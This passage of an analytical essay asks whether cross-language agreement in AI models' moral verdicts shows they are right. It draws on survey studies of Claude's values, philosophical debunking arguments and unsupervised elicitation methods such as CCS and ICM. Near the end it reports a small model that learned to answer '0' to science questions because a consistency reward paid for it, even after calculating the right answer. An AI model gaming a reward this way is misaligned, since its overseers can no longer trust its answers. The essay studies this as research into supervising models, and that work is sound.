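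The distances shrank mainly between the countries psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and the rest. Within each group, they stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model therefore mostly removed the differences between WEIRD countries and others, rather than making all countries alike.

Questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex produced most of this effect, because the model's answers in every language stayed close to the range found in WEIRD countries. One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive on these subjects than people outside those countries, which is probably a mistake. The paper is inconsistent about what a negative difference means, and its discussion describes people in WEIRD countries as more accepting, so answers close to theirs should be more permissive. The figures from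 Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also show more permissive answers, although from different models.

The model's ratings of political violence varied more than people's did. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the ratings depended on how the model interpreted the phrase "political violence", which could cover anything from a scuffle at a march to an assassination. A tester who saw the ratings differ between languages might conclude that cultures disagree about political violence, but people in nearly every country reject it.

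### When the user names a country

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 answers differently when a user writing in English says where they live. The study used 55 items from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them. The study did not vary the language, so it cannot show how Claude would have answered in Arabic or Hindi.

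Pourdavood first asked the survey questions directly, five times each. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 items with enough valid answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. It gave an army takeover a rating of 1 as a feature of democracy, while the lowest national average was 2.87.

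This is less extraordinary than it sounds, because Pourdavood compared one respondent with national averages. A country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. In the country that averaged 9.02, at least half of the respondents must have answered 9 or 10. Many people hold each of Claude's opinions, even though no country's average matches them. It is more telling that Claude took the extreme position on so many different subjects and gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 items.

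Pourdavood then rewrote each item as a request for advice. In one, the parent of a gay 19-year-old is torn between disapproving grandparents and a supportive wife. Some prompts began by saying which of twelve countries the user was writing from, including Sweden, Nigeria, Egypt and Bangladesh. Another copy of Claude rated the position each piece of advice implied, and a human checked 40 of the ratings and largely agreed.

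Naming a country shifted ratings by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and the shift wasn't statistically significant for any country. In three-quarters of the comparisons, the rating didn't change. When it did, it moved towards the opinions of people in the named country 60% of the time. Claude seldom told users that the answer depended on their own culture or values. It was most direct about gender and family, where 80% of its replies gave a clear recommendation.

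Earlier Claude models were among the best at adapting in the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. "Reply from the perspective of an Egyptian person" is a request for an imitation, so a model might reasonably treat it as a question about Egyptians. "I'm writing to you from Egypt" leaves the model to judge whether location matters, and it might reasonably treat this as a question about what to do.

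Pourdavood suspects that Claude's written principles push it to extremes. The instruction "Choose the response that is least discriminatory" has no natural stopping point, so a model that follows it consistently will reach the end of the scale. These principles predate the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The explanation is plausible, but the study couldn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the training text or the human ratings. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, made Claude refuse more often but hardly changed its answers, which shows only that the opinions came from some kind of training. The ten models in the earlier study also gave average ratings close to 10 for homosexuality in German, Dutch and English, and most of them came from companies other than Anthropic.

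### Lessons from the same story

Survey questions are an artificial way to learn about values. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models to state the moral of a story instead. (Piper is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Kelsey Piper.) They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each into all 14 countries' languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, which gave 588 morals. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

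The team used software to score how similar two morals were in meaning. Nearly all the models produced morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models' morals varied more than people's, but they also matched human morals poorly, so the variation probably reflected low quality.

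The result is weaker evidence of cultural flattening than it appears, because people who shared a language also disagreed with each other. Two morals from different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so most of the variety among people was individual. One model answering in 14 languages is a little like a single polyglot, who would probably also look more consistent than 14 different people, whatever the polyglot's culture.

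Wu and Piper also showed readers pairs of morals and asked which they preferred. Readers slightly favoured morals by people from their own region and language. But they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those from their own culture. People may thus welcome a homogenized answer even where few of them would have come up with it. Measuring fit by asking people which answers they like could therefore give a very different result from comparing the model's answers with people's own.

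### A perfect score on the neglectful parent

In the invented figures below, most English speakers think an adult may refuse to support a neglectful parent, and most speakers of each of the other four languages disagree. Three imaginary models answer the question in all five languages. "Yes" means that refusing is permissible.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Matching pairs | Majorities matched |
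|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who say "yes" | 65% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 45% | | |
| Model A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Model B | no | no | no | no | no | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Model C | yes | no | no | no | no | 6 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

Model A gives the English-speaking majority's verdict in every language. It gets a perfect agreement score but contradicts the majority in four of the five languages. If the five language groups count equally, only 37% of people share its verdict. Model C, which gives the majority's verdict in each language, has the lowest agreement score of the three models.

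Correcting for chance agreement wouldn't reveal that Model A's answers reflect one culture. If it gave the English-speaking majority's answers to a hundred questions, some "yes" and some "no", and gave the same answers in every language, its kappa would be 1.

Real models may be less uniform than Model A on this question. Labat and colleagues found that answers about caring for an ill parent varied with the language much more than answers about sex discrimination. But they tested older models, and in Pourdavood's tests Claude's advice on family questions hardly changed when the user named a different country.

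Model A could still be right, since a majority can be wrong about what children owe their parents. But its agreement score doesn't indicate that most Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish speakers would reject its verdict, or that most would accept Model B's.

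## Does it count against a judgment that it came mostly from English text?

A student can learn true geometry from an English textbook. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Model A could therefore be right about the neglectful parent, even though it repeated the English-speaking majority's verdict in all five languages. But the verdict's origin matters to a tester who also wants to know whether the verdict is a reason to believe anything about the parent.

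### Piper's defence of a shared answer

Some researchers treat the Western liberal slant of current models as a bias that developers should correct. Piper, who found much the same liberal answers in six languages, disagrees. "I am not a cultural relativist," Piper writes, and a model that thinks a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son "is getting the right answer". Written out in steps, the argument is:

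1. Whether a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son has the same right answer everywhere.
2. The right answer is yes.
3. A model that answers yes in English, Arabic and Hindi is therefore right in all three languages.
4. If developers retrained it to match people who favour sons, it would become wrong in some languages.
5. Developers shouldn't make a model wrong in order to please people who prefer the wrong answer.

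Piper adds that anyone who wants a sexist model badly enough can train one.

These steps don't depend on how the model learned its answer, so the answer's English origin doesn't count against them. They also don't depend on agreement across languages. Anyone who accepts step 2 knows the answer before asking the model. In the case of the neglectful parent, many readers would not accept an equivalent of step 2, and a supervisor who cannot judge the answer has no premise to use as step 2.

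Piper also denies that there is a neutral alternative. The Biden and Trump administrations both floated proposals for "unbiased" AI, but Piper thinks that removing some of the internet's biases would only introduce others. A model that gave each country its own majority's view would not be neutral either, because where most people favour sons, it would support that view against the daughters who disagree.

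### Correctness and legitimacy

If a judge hears her own brother's case, the other side can object that she should not have heard it, even if her verdict is right. The objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether the people who made a decision had the standing to make it. One can object to a model's shared answers in the same way without claiming that any of them is false.

Pourdavood raises a concern of this kind about Claude's constitution, because the people who chose its principles worked within one cultural tradition. Users in many countries bring Claude their personal dilemmas, and Pourdavood worries that its advice will gradually shape how they think about contested moral questions. Pourdavood proposes involving people from around the world in writing the principles. An earlier experiment also sought outside input, but only from Americans. About 1,000 of them helped write a constitution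 through an online deliberation platform, and the resulting model showed less measured bias than one trained on the researchers' own version.

Even a worldwide process would settle only whether a principle is legitimate. If most participants favoured sons, they could produce a principle that was legitimate but wrong, while a philosopher working alone might write a correct principle but have no authority to impose it. So Piper's confidence that the model is right about daughters doesn't answer Pourdavood, and a complaint about who wrote the constitution doesn't show that Piper is mistaken.

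The complaint is more serious when people can't easily get a different answer. A newspaper's advice columnist needs no mandate, because readers can ignore the column or buy another paper. Switching models may help less, since Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found similar value profiles in models from American, European and Chinese companies.

A shared answer could also crowd out other views, which would be a loss even if the answer were correct. If almost everyone with an ageing parent gets the same verdict, fewer people will hear the arguments against it, and fewer will understand the reasons for it. The verdict may then enter the training data of later models through text that people write with a model's help, and if it is wrong, fewer people will notice.

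Piper offers a partial answer. She thinks a good model would help users make the strongest case both for and against their own opinions, which it could do in every language without changing its verdict. Piper also likes the idea of people sharing one reality instead of living in separate bubbles, and gives the example of Twitter users who ask the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. Shared answers about facts let people argue about the same events, but it is less obvious that people need shared answers about what they owe their parents.

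### Convictions that people owe to their upbringing

Legitimacy aside, a supervisor still has to decide how far to trust a verdict the model learned from one culture's writing. People face a similar problem with their own convictions. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes growing up in a communist community in Montreal and remaining an uncompromising egalitarian. He imagines discovering an identical twin, raised in a middle-of-the-road home, who tolerates limited inequality. Cohen admits this would disturb his confidence, even if the twin offered no new arguments.

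Cohen turns the worry into an argument. It is irrational to believe one view rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view. On reflection, many people would admit that they differ from their opponents because of upbringing, not because they have better grounds. It follows that many political and religious convictions are irrational. Cohen finds this conclusion hard to accept and isn't sure the argument is sound.

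The argument doesn't apply to everything people learn as children. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round would have believed it flat after a different upbringing, but still has overwhelming grounds for thinking it round. But the argument can apply to very abstract beliefs. Cohen studied philosophy at Oxford, where he learned to distinguish statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those true for more substantial reasons. People of his generation who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked this distinction, mostly rejected it. Cohen had picked Oxford because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts, a reason that has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

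*Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) considers the possibility that both schools had equally weighty reasons and each side was more familiar with its own. If Cohen thinks this happened, he should lose confidence. A model trained mostly on English text may be in the same position on family duty. It may have been trained on many more arguments for an adult's independence than for honouring a parent regardless, and a different mixture of text might have led it to the opposite judgment.

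### The debunking argument

A debunking argument explains why someone holds a belief in a way that removes the reason to trust it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies one to human values. Natural selection favoured creatures that valued their own survival and their offspring. Realists think that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes, so they have to explain how selection relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, most of our values are probably wrong. If realists say that grasping those truths helped our ancestors survive, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a bad explanation of our values. Street concludes that realism is mistaken, not that people should give up their values.

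With training in place of natural selection, the argument is:

1. The model gives its verdict because its training text and human ratings favoured that verdict.
2. They would have favoured it whether or not it was true.
3. If a source would give a verdict whether or not it was true, then getting that verdict from it is no evidence for the verdict.
4. The model's verdict is therefore no evidence in any language, and agreement between its languages adds none.

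Like a stuck thermometer, such a source may still happen to be right, so the argument leaves open whether the model's verdict is true.

The second premise is harder to assess. If daughters deserve an education, it is hard to describe a world otherwise like ours in which they don't, so it isn't clear which cases "whether or not it was true" compares. The debunker can avoid this problem by claiming that whatever made the view common in English text had no tendency to make *true* moral views common. This is close to how Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, understands such worries. Cohen should be troubled that his actual belief may not be reliably formed, rather than simply that he might have believed otherwise.

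Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Training text could do the same for a model's verdict on daughters. English-language writers once widely accepted that sons should come first. If later writers rejected this view because the arguments for it were bad, the text records the results of their reasoning, and the verdict of a model trained on it is some evidence. Street also lists rational reflection among the influences on human values.

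But if the newer view spread only because families became rich enough to educate everyone, the debunker's premise stands. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody can say in what proportion. In the case of the neglectful parent, an economic explanation is easy to find. Refusing support is more comfortable where the state pays pensions, and a strict duty of support is convenient for the old where it doesn't.

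### Does the argument undermine every view a model has learned?

The argument would apply equally to a model trained mostly on Arabic text that forbade the refusal in all five languages. It would also apply to Model C, which gave each community's majority verdict, if it learned its Arabic verdict from Arabic text and its Chinese verdict from Chinese text. The people in those majorities also learned their views from families, schools and books. A critic who dismisses the English view because of its origin but adopts the local one has applied the argument to only one side.

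Street's version applies more widely, because all human communities share an evolutionary history. Street traces several widespread judgments to natural selection, including that we have reason to promote our relatives' interests and to shun people who deliberately harm us. The first judgment favours supporting a neglectful parent, while the second may count against it. Even if Arabic, Chinese and English speakers all agreed about the parent, they might share an error much older than any of their languages.

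The answer changes if moral relativism is true. Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that such arguments presuppose objective moral truths. If a community's own standards determine what is right for its members, then Arabic text is a good source for the standards of an Arabic-speaking community, and English text is a poor one. A relativist can therefore object to the English view in particular, but a universalist who does so has to explain why English text is a worse guide than any other.

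A universalist who demands an independent reason to trust a source before giving it any weight is demanding too much, as Vavova shows in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*. People can check what they see against what they hear, but if they set aside everything they have learned through their senses, they have nothing left to check with. They would even have to set aside evolutionary theory, and with it the debunker's own evidence. The same demand would require us to discard a language model's answer about the shape of the earth, because the model learned that from text too.

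### What would an independent reason look like?

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova proposes the weaker rule that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They don't first have to prove that they are reliable. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

Vavova illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a video, read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and conclude that they do. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data as supporting that conclusion. A volunteer can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so luckily I wasn't in that half." The experimenters, however, have no evidence that anyone manipulated them, so the mere possibility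 that someone did gives them no reason to worry.

Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, thought that people with good reasons for a belief could simply count it as luck that their upbringing had pointed them towards the truth. A supporter of the English verdict could likewise say that adults may refuse, that the model gives the same answer, and that it was luckily trained on the right text. Vavova's example of the volunteer shows the problem with this reply, because someone who held the opposite view could say the same about a model trained on Arabic text.

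A universalist does have independent evidence of possible error about the neglectful parent. Careful writers in different traditions have reached different conclusions, and the model's verdict may depend on which tradition supplied most of its text. A tester who sets aside their own opinion about parents may have no reason to rank one tradition above another. Vavova thinks Cohen was probably in this position. The distinction is either sound or not, so if neither school was better, something misled the students at one of them, and that school could have been Oxford.

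Vavova reports that White attributes the worry about a belief's origin entirely to disagreement. If so, a view's origin in English text would matter only because other people disagree with the view. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, yet everyone would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Similarly, a developer's training could distort a model's verdict even if no community disputes it.

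Independent evidence can also favour one side. Vavova imagines that Quine was charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was boring. Cohen could then suspect that Harvard's students, rather than Oxford's, had been swayed by a teacher's charisma, without assuming anything about the distinction itself. For daughters' education, a tester could check the factual claims behind each view. If people favour sons because they think girls learn less well, the tester can check that belief against exam results without assuming anything about what daughters deserve. For the neglectful parent, a developer's records might show that raters had marked down every answer that mentioned family duty, whatever its reasoning. That would be a specific reason to distrust the model's judgment that refusing is permissible, and a much better one than the share of English in its training data.

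### How much support is left?

Cohen was examining his own beliefs, but a tester is deciding whether to accept someone else's. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) uses "debunking" to mean the common practice of rejecting what people tell us because we think they are biased, and asks how often it can help us rationally keep our own beliefs when others disagree. Debunking is especially tempting with a language model, because every answer has a suspicious origin that users can bring up only when they dislike the answer.

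A tester can avoid this by deciding how reliable English-language writing is on a type of question before seeing the verdict. Suppose the tester starts out undecided about the neglectful parent and thinks such writing is right about family duty 60% of the time. If the model repeats the view in that writing, its first answer raises the tester's confidence from 50% to 60%, and its answers in the other four languages add nothing. Five matching, independent answers with the same reliability would have raised it to 88%.

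Learning that all five verdicts came from English text should therefore lower the tester's confidence from 88% to 60%. It should fall below 50% only if the tester has evidence that English-language writing is wrong about family duty more often than it is right.

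## Does selecting for consistency pick out true answers?

To decide how far to trust a model's verdict on the neglectful parent, the tester needed an outside estimate of how often English-language writing is right about family duty. Some researchers hope to do without such outside help. They search for the most consistent set of answers a model can give and treat that set as true, although a consistency check normally shows only that at least one answer is wrong. Someone who accepts a verdict because it is the same in five languages reasons in a similar way.

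### Reading answers from a model's activations

A model may repeat a falsehood because people often write it, or because the people who rated its answers believed it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the right answer inside the model even when its output is wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses only the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.

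For each yes/no question they write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true. They record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and the average for all "No" texts from each "No" text. This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself. They then train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability *p* that a text is true. The training uses no correct answers. It only minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

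loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises any probe that doesn't put one of the two probabilities near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

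On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Trying to mislead one model by first showing it a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

CCS sorts texts into two groups but doesn't indicate which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues used some known answers to choose the labelling with the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to choose without any. They argued that the method works because truth is consistent under negation and few other features of a model's activations are.

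### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require much more than consistency under negation. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole collection of statements as true or false and scores the labels together:

score = *α* × Σ log P(label *i* | statement *i* and all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

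P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to one label, given all the other statements and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the rest. The last term counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be correct. The constant *α* sets the balance between the sum and this count.

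Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and early on it sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it move away from a poor starting point. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

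The table compares the accuracy of CCS, models trained on ICM's labels, and models trained on reference labels. The reference labels are correct answers in every row except the third, where they are one person's preferences.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception correct? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
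| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

These results are so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments on files that contained no correct labels, and one team member reproduced the findings with separate code. The blog task is the closest to superhuman supervision, because people got only about 60% right. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with feedback from an ICM-trained model. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

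ICM can find only patterns that the model already treats as natural. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. On everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 65% to 86%. Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, from 52% to 60%, at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

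"Accuracy" here means agreement with the benchmark's labels, which came from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The benchmark's creators discarded ambiguous cases, for example by requiring four out of five workers to agree, so a question like the one about the neglectful parent might well have been excluded. The experiment shows that these models contain a coherent picture of what English speakers agree on and that ICM can recover it, which we would expect whether or not those speakers were right.

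### Where the guidance comes from

ICM can find correct answers without being given any, which Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute to guidance from pre-training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set, and show that ICM maximises something close to this. Their theory predicts that such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates whatever process generates the right answers.

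That condition is plausible for school maths, since people have published many correct solutions. For moral questions, a model trained on text approximates what the writers of that text would say, so selecting its most coherent answers yields the truth only if those writers were mostly right.

The most coherent opinion doesn't even have to be the most popular one. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, there is a 30% probability that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% is spread evenly over four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. Similarly, if a minority of writers hold one tightly connected set of views on family, work and religion, and the majority combine their views in many different ways, the most coherent set of moral verdicts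 could be the minority's.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting is a fairer test than morality because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the bettor can make money whoever wins.

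The team then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its error on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
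| Paraphrase | The same forecast for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A translation is a kind of paraphrase, so the third row is the closest to a cross-lingual test. It is much weaker than the first row. One reason may be that the paraphrase check is easy to pass. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the paraphrase and negation checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

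Paleka and colleagues tested only a small number of forecasters, and they point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Such a correlation can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. They tested that separately by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

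### Any feature can pass

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features besides truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no feature of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Let *h*(*q*) be any such feature, with the value 1 or 0 for each question *q*. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

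*p*(yes) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

The first term of the loss becomes [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The letter-counting probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, the same as a probe that answers every question correctly. A second theorem shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers and has the same loss.

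The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they can be as simple as the probe CCS uses. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The accuracy of CCS and two similar methods fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word with perfect accuracy.

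In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's. With a model given additional training in following instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

The third version resembles a cultural bias more closely. Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The final question in each prompt didn't include her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given about companies and did well on everything else. A tester who checked such a probe only on animals and albums would have missed the bias.

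Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a method that looks for the main direction in which activations vary and ignores consistency. The two methods made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little. The predictions depended on which feature was most prominent in the activations.

They expected later methods to have the same weakness, even with stricter consistency requirements. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups and cultures believe, and each group's beliefs may be consistent in all the ways that the truth is. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a solution because it requires the labels to form a single concept, but labels that track what Alice thinks would also meet that requirement.

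### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on data designed to be difficult. These included CCS and methods that learn from correct answers to easier questions. The team also tested a method similar to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly shows a model its own earlier labels as examples. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM, which the team did not test.

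In one experiment, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The prompt also said that a professor favoured one solution, which the researchers had picked at random. This cue reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than two. The researchers think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

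Another experiment used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for whether each statement was true and whether it was left-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than truth. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost all of them still did. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

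Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted a method to give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to political claims, which have no agreed answer. Their measure approaches 100% when the political scores cluster in the middle, and equals 50% when the political and maths scores are distributed identically. No method that worked without correct labels for this task reached 60%, even though some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

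The low scores had more than one cause. The method related to ICM did well on maths but assigned about as much confidence to its verdicts on politics as to those on maths. CCS partly sorted the items by whether they were mathematical or political. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic mixture of the two sets. All the experiments used Llama 3.1 models without post-training, so a current assistant might do better.

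The overconfidence matters for moral questions because a supervisor who uses such a method on the neglectful parent case could get a definite verdict, with no sign that the question is harder to settle than an arithmetic problem. Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct labels, and they warn that someone without labels might not notice until the method failed badly.

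### What is right and what writers call decent

Farquhar and colleagues' construction also applies to cross-lingual tests. Any rule that bases its verdict only on a question's content will give the same verdict in every language. If moral questions have one right answer everywhere, "say what is right" is such a rule. "Say what most writers of the training text regard as decent" is another, provided it refers to the training text in all languages and not only the language of the question. Both rules imply that one should miss a dinner to help an injured stranger. They may give different verdicts on the neglectful parent, but translating the question into Hindi changes neither verdict, so cross-lingual agreement cannot show which rule a system follows.

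That much follows from logic, but the claim that real models follow the second rule when the two conflict, as the probes followed Alice, rests on analogy. The experiments with probes and labels were in English and mostly concerned questions with checkable answers, and in many of them the researchers had planted the distracting feature. The methods also searched a model's activations for one pattern among many, while a cross-lingual test uses only the answers that the model gives after post-training. A model might represent both what is right and what writers call decent, and state what is right.

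An experiment could test the analogy with an invented legal code in place of moral truth. Researchers would write a code of family duties for an imaginary country, so that each question had a known answer. They would train a model on the code in five languages and on a much larger amount of English commentary that is wrong about certain points. For instance, the commentators might write that neglected children are exempt from supporting their parents when under the code they aren't. The researchers would then ask the model in all five languages what the code requires.

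If the analogy holds, the model will often repeat the commentators' mistakes in all five languages, and its mistaken verdicts will match across languages about as often as its correct ones. If agreement does pick out correct answers, the mistakes should appear mainly in English, and the verdicts should differ between languages. Varying the amount of commentary would show how much is needed for the misreading to spread. The researchers could also run ICM on the translated questions and see whether its labels match the code or the commentators' reading. Even if agreement picked out correct answers in this test, that would be only mildly reassuring about morality, because the model can read the code but there is no text known to state what is right.

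### When agreement is rewarded

Agreement is even weaker evidence once developers train a model to produce it. Several training methods reward a model for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts, and a developer could do the same across languages. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, learned to give "0" as its final answer to different science questions. In one attempt, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered "0" and received full reward because all its other attempts had done the same. Even *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, accepts that consistency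 alone doesn't guarantee honesty. Matching verdicts are some evidence before such training, because a model whose answers varied independently would seldom produce them, but after it the model gives matching verdicts whether or not it has found the right answer.

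## When does agreement help people supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Agreement between languages is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. Suppose a supervisor who knows no Mexican law asks a model whether that law obliges an adult to support a parent who neglected them, and the model gives the same answer in Spanish, English and Arabic. The supervisor has some reason to trust that answer. Because the question specifies a country, the right answer is the same in every language. The model's likely mistakes differ between languages, since in Arabic it might rely on the law of an Arab country and in English on a careless summary. The model's answers also draw on partly separate evidence, because the Spanish training text probably includes Mexican statutes and judgments that nobody has translated.

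Agreement loses much of its value if any of these conditions fails, and all three are in doubt when the supervisor asks whether the adult may *morally* refuse. Relativists may deny that the question has one right answer. The model may also apply a single English-centred view in every language, in which case its answers together would amount to little more than one independent answer.

### Factual questions as the favourable case

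Factual questions often meet the conditions. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) asked two small models short factual questions in six languages. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. It was therefore right in English and wrong in Japanese on at least about a quarter of the questions, and comparing the answers could expose such errors. The true gap is probably smaller, because the AI grader wrongly rejected some Japanese answers. The correct answers were things like names, numbers and dates, so two wrong answers would seldom match by chance, whereas two wrong yes-or-no verdicts easily can.

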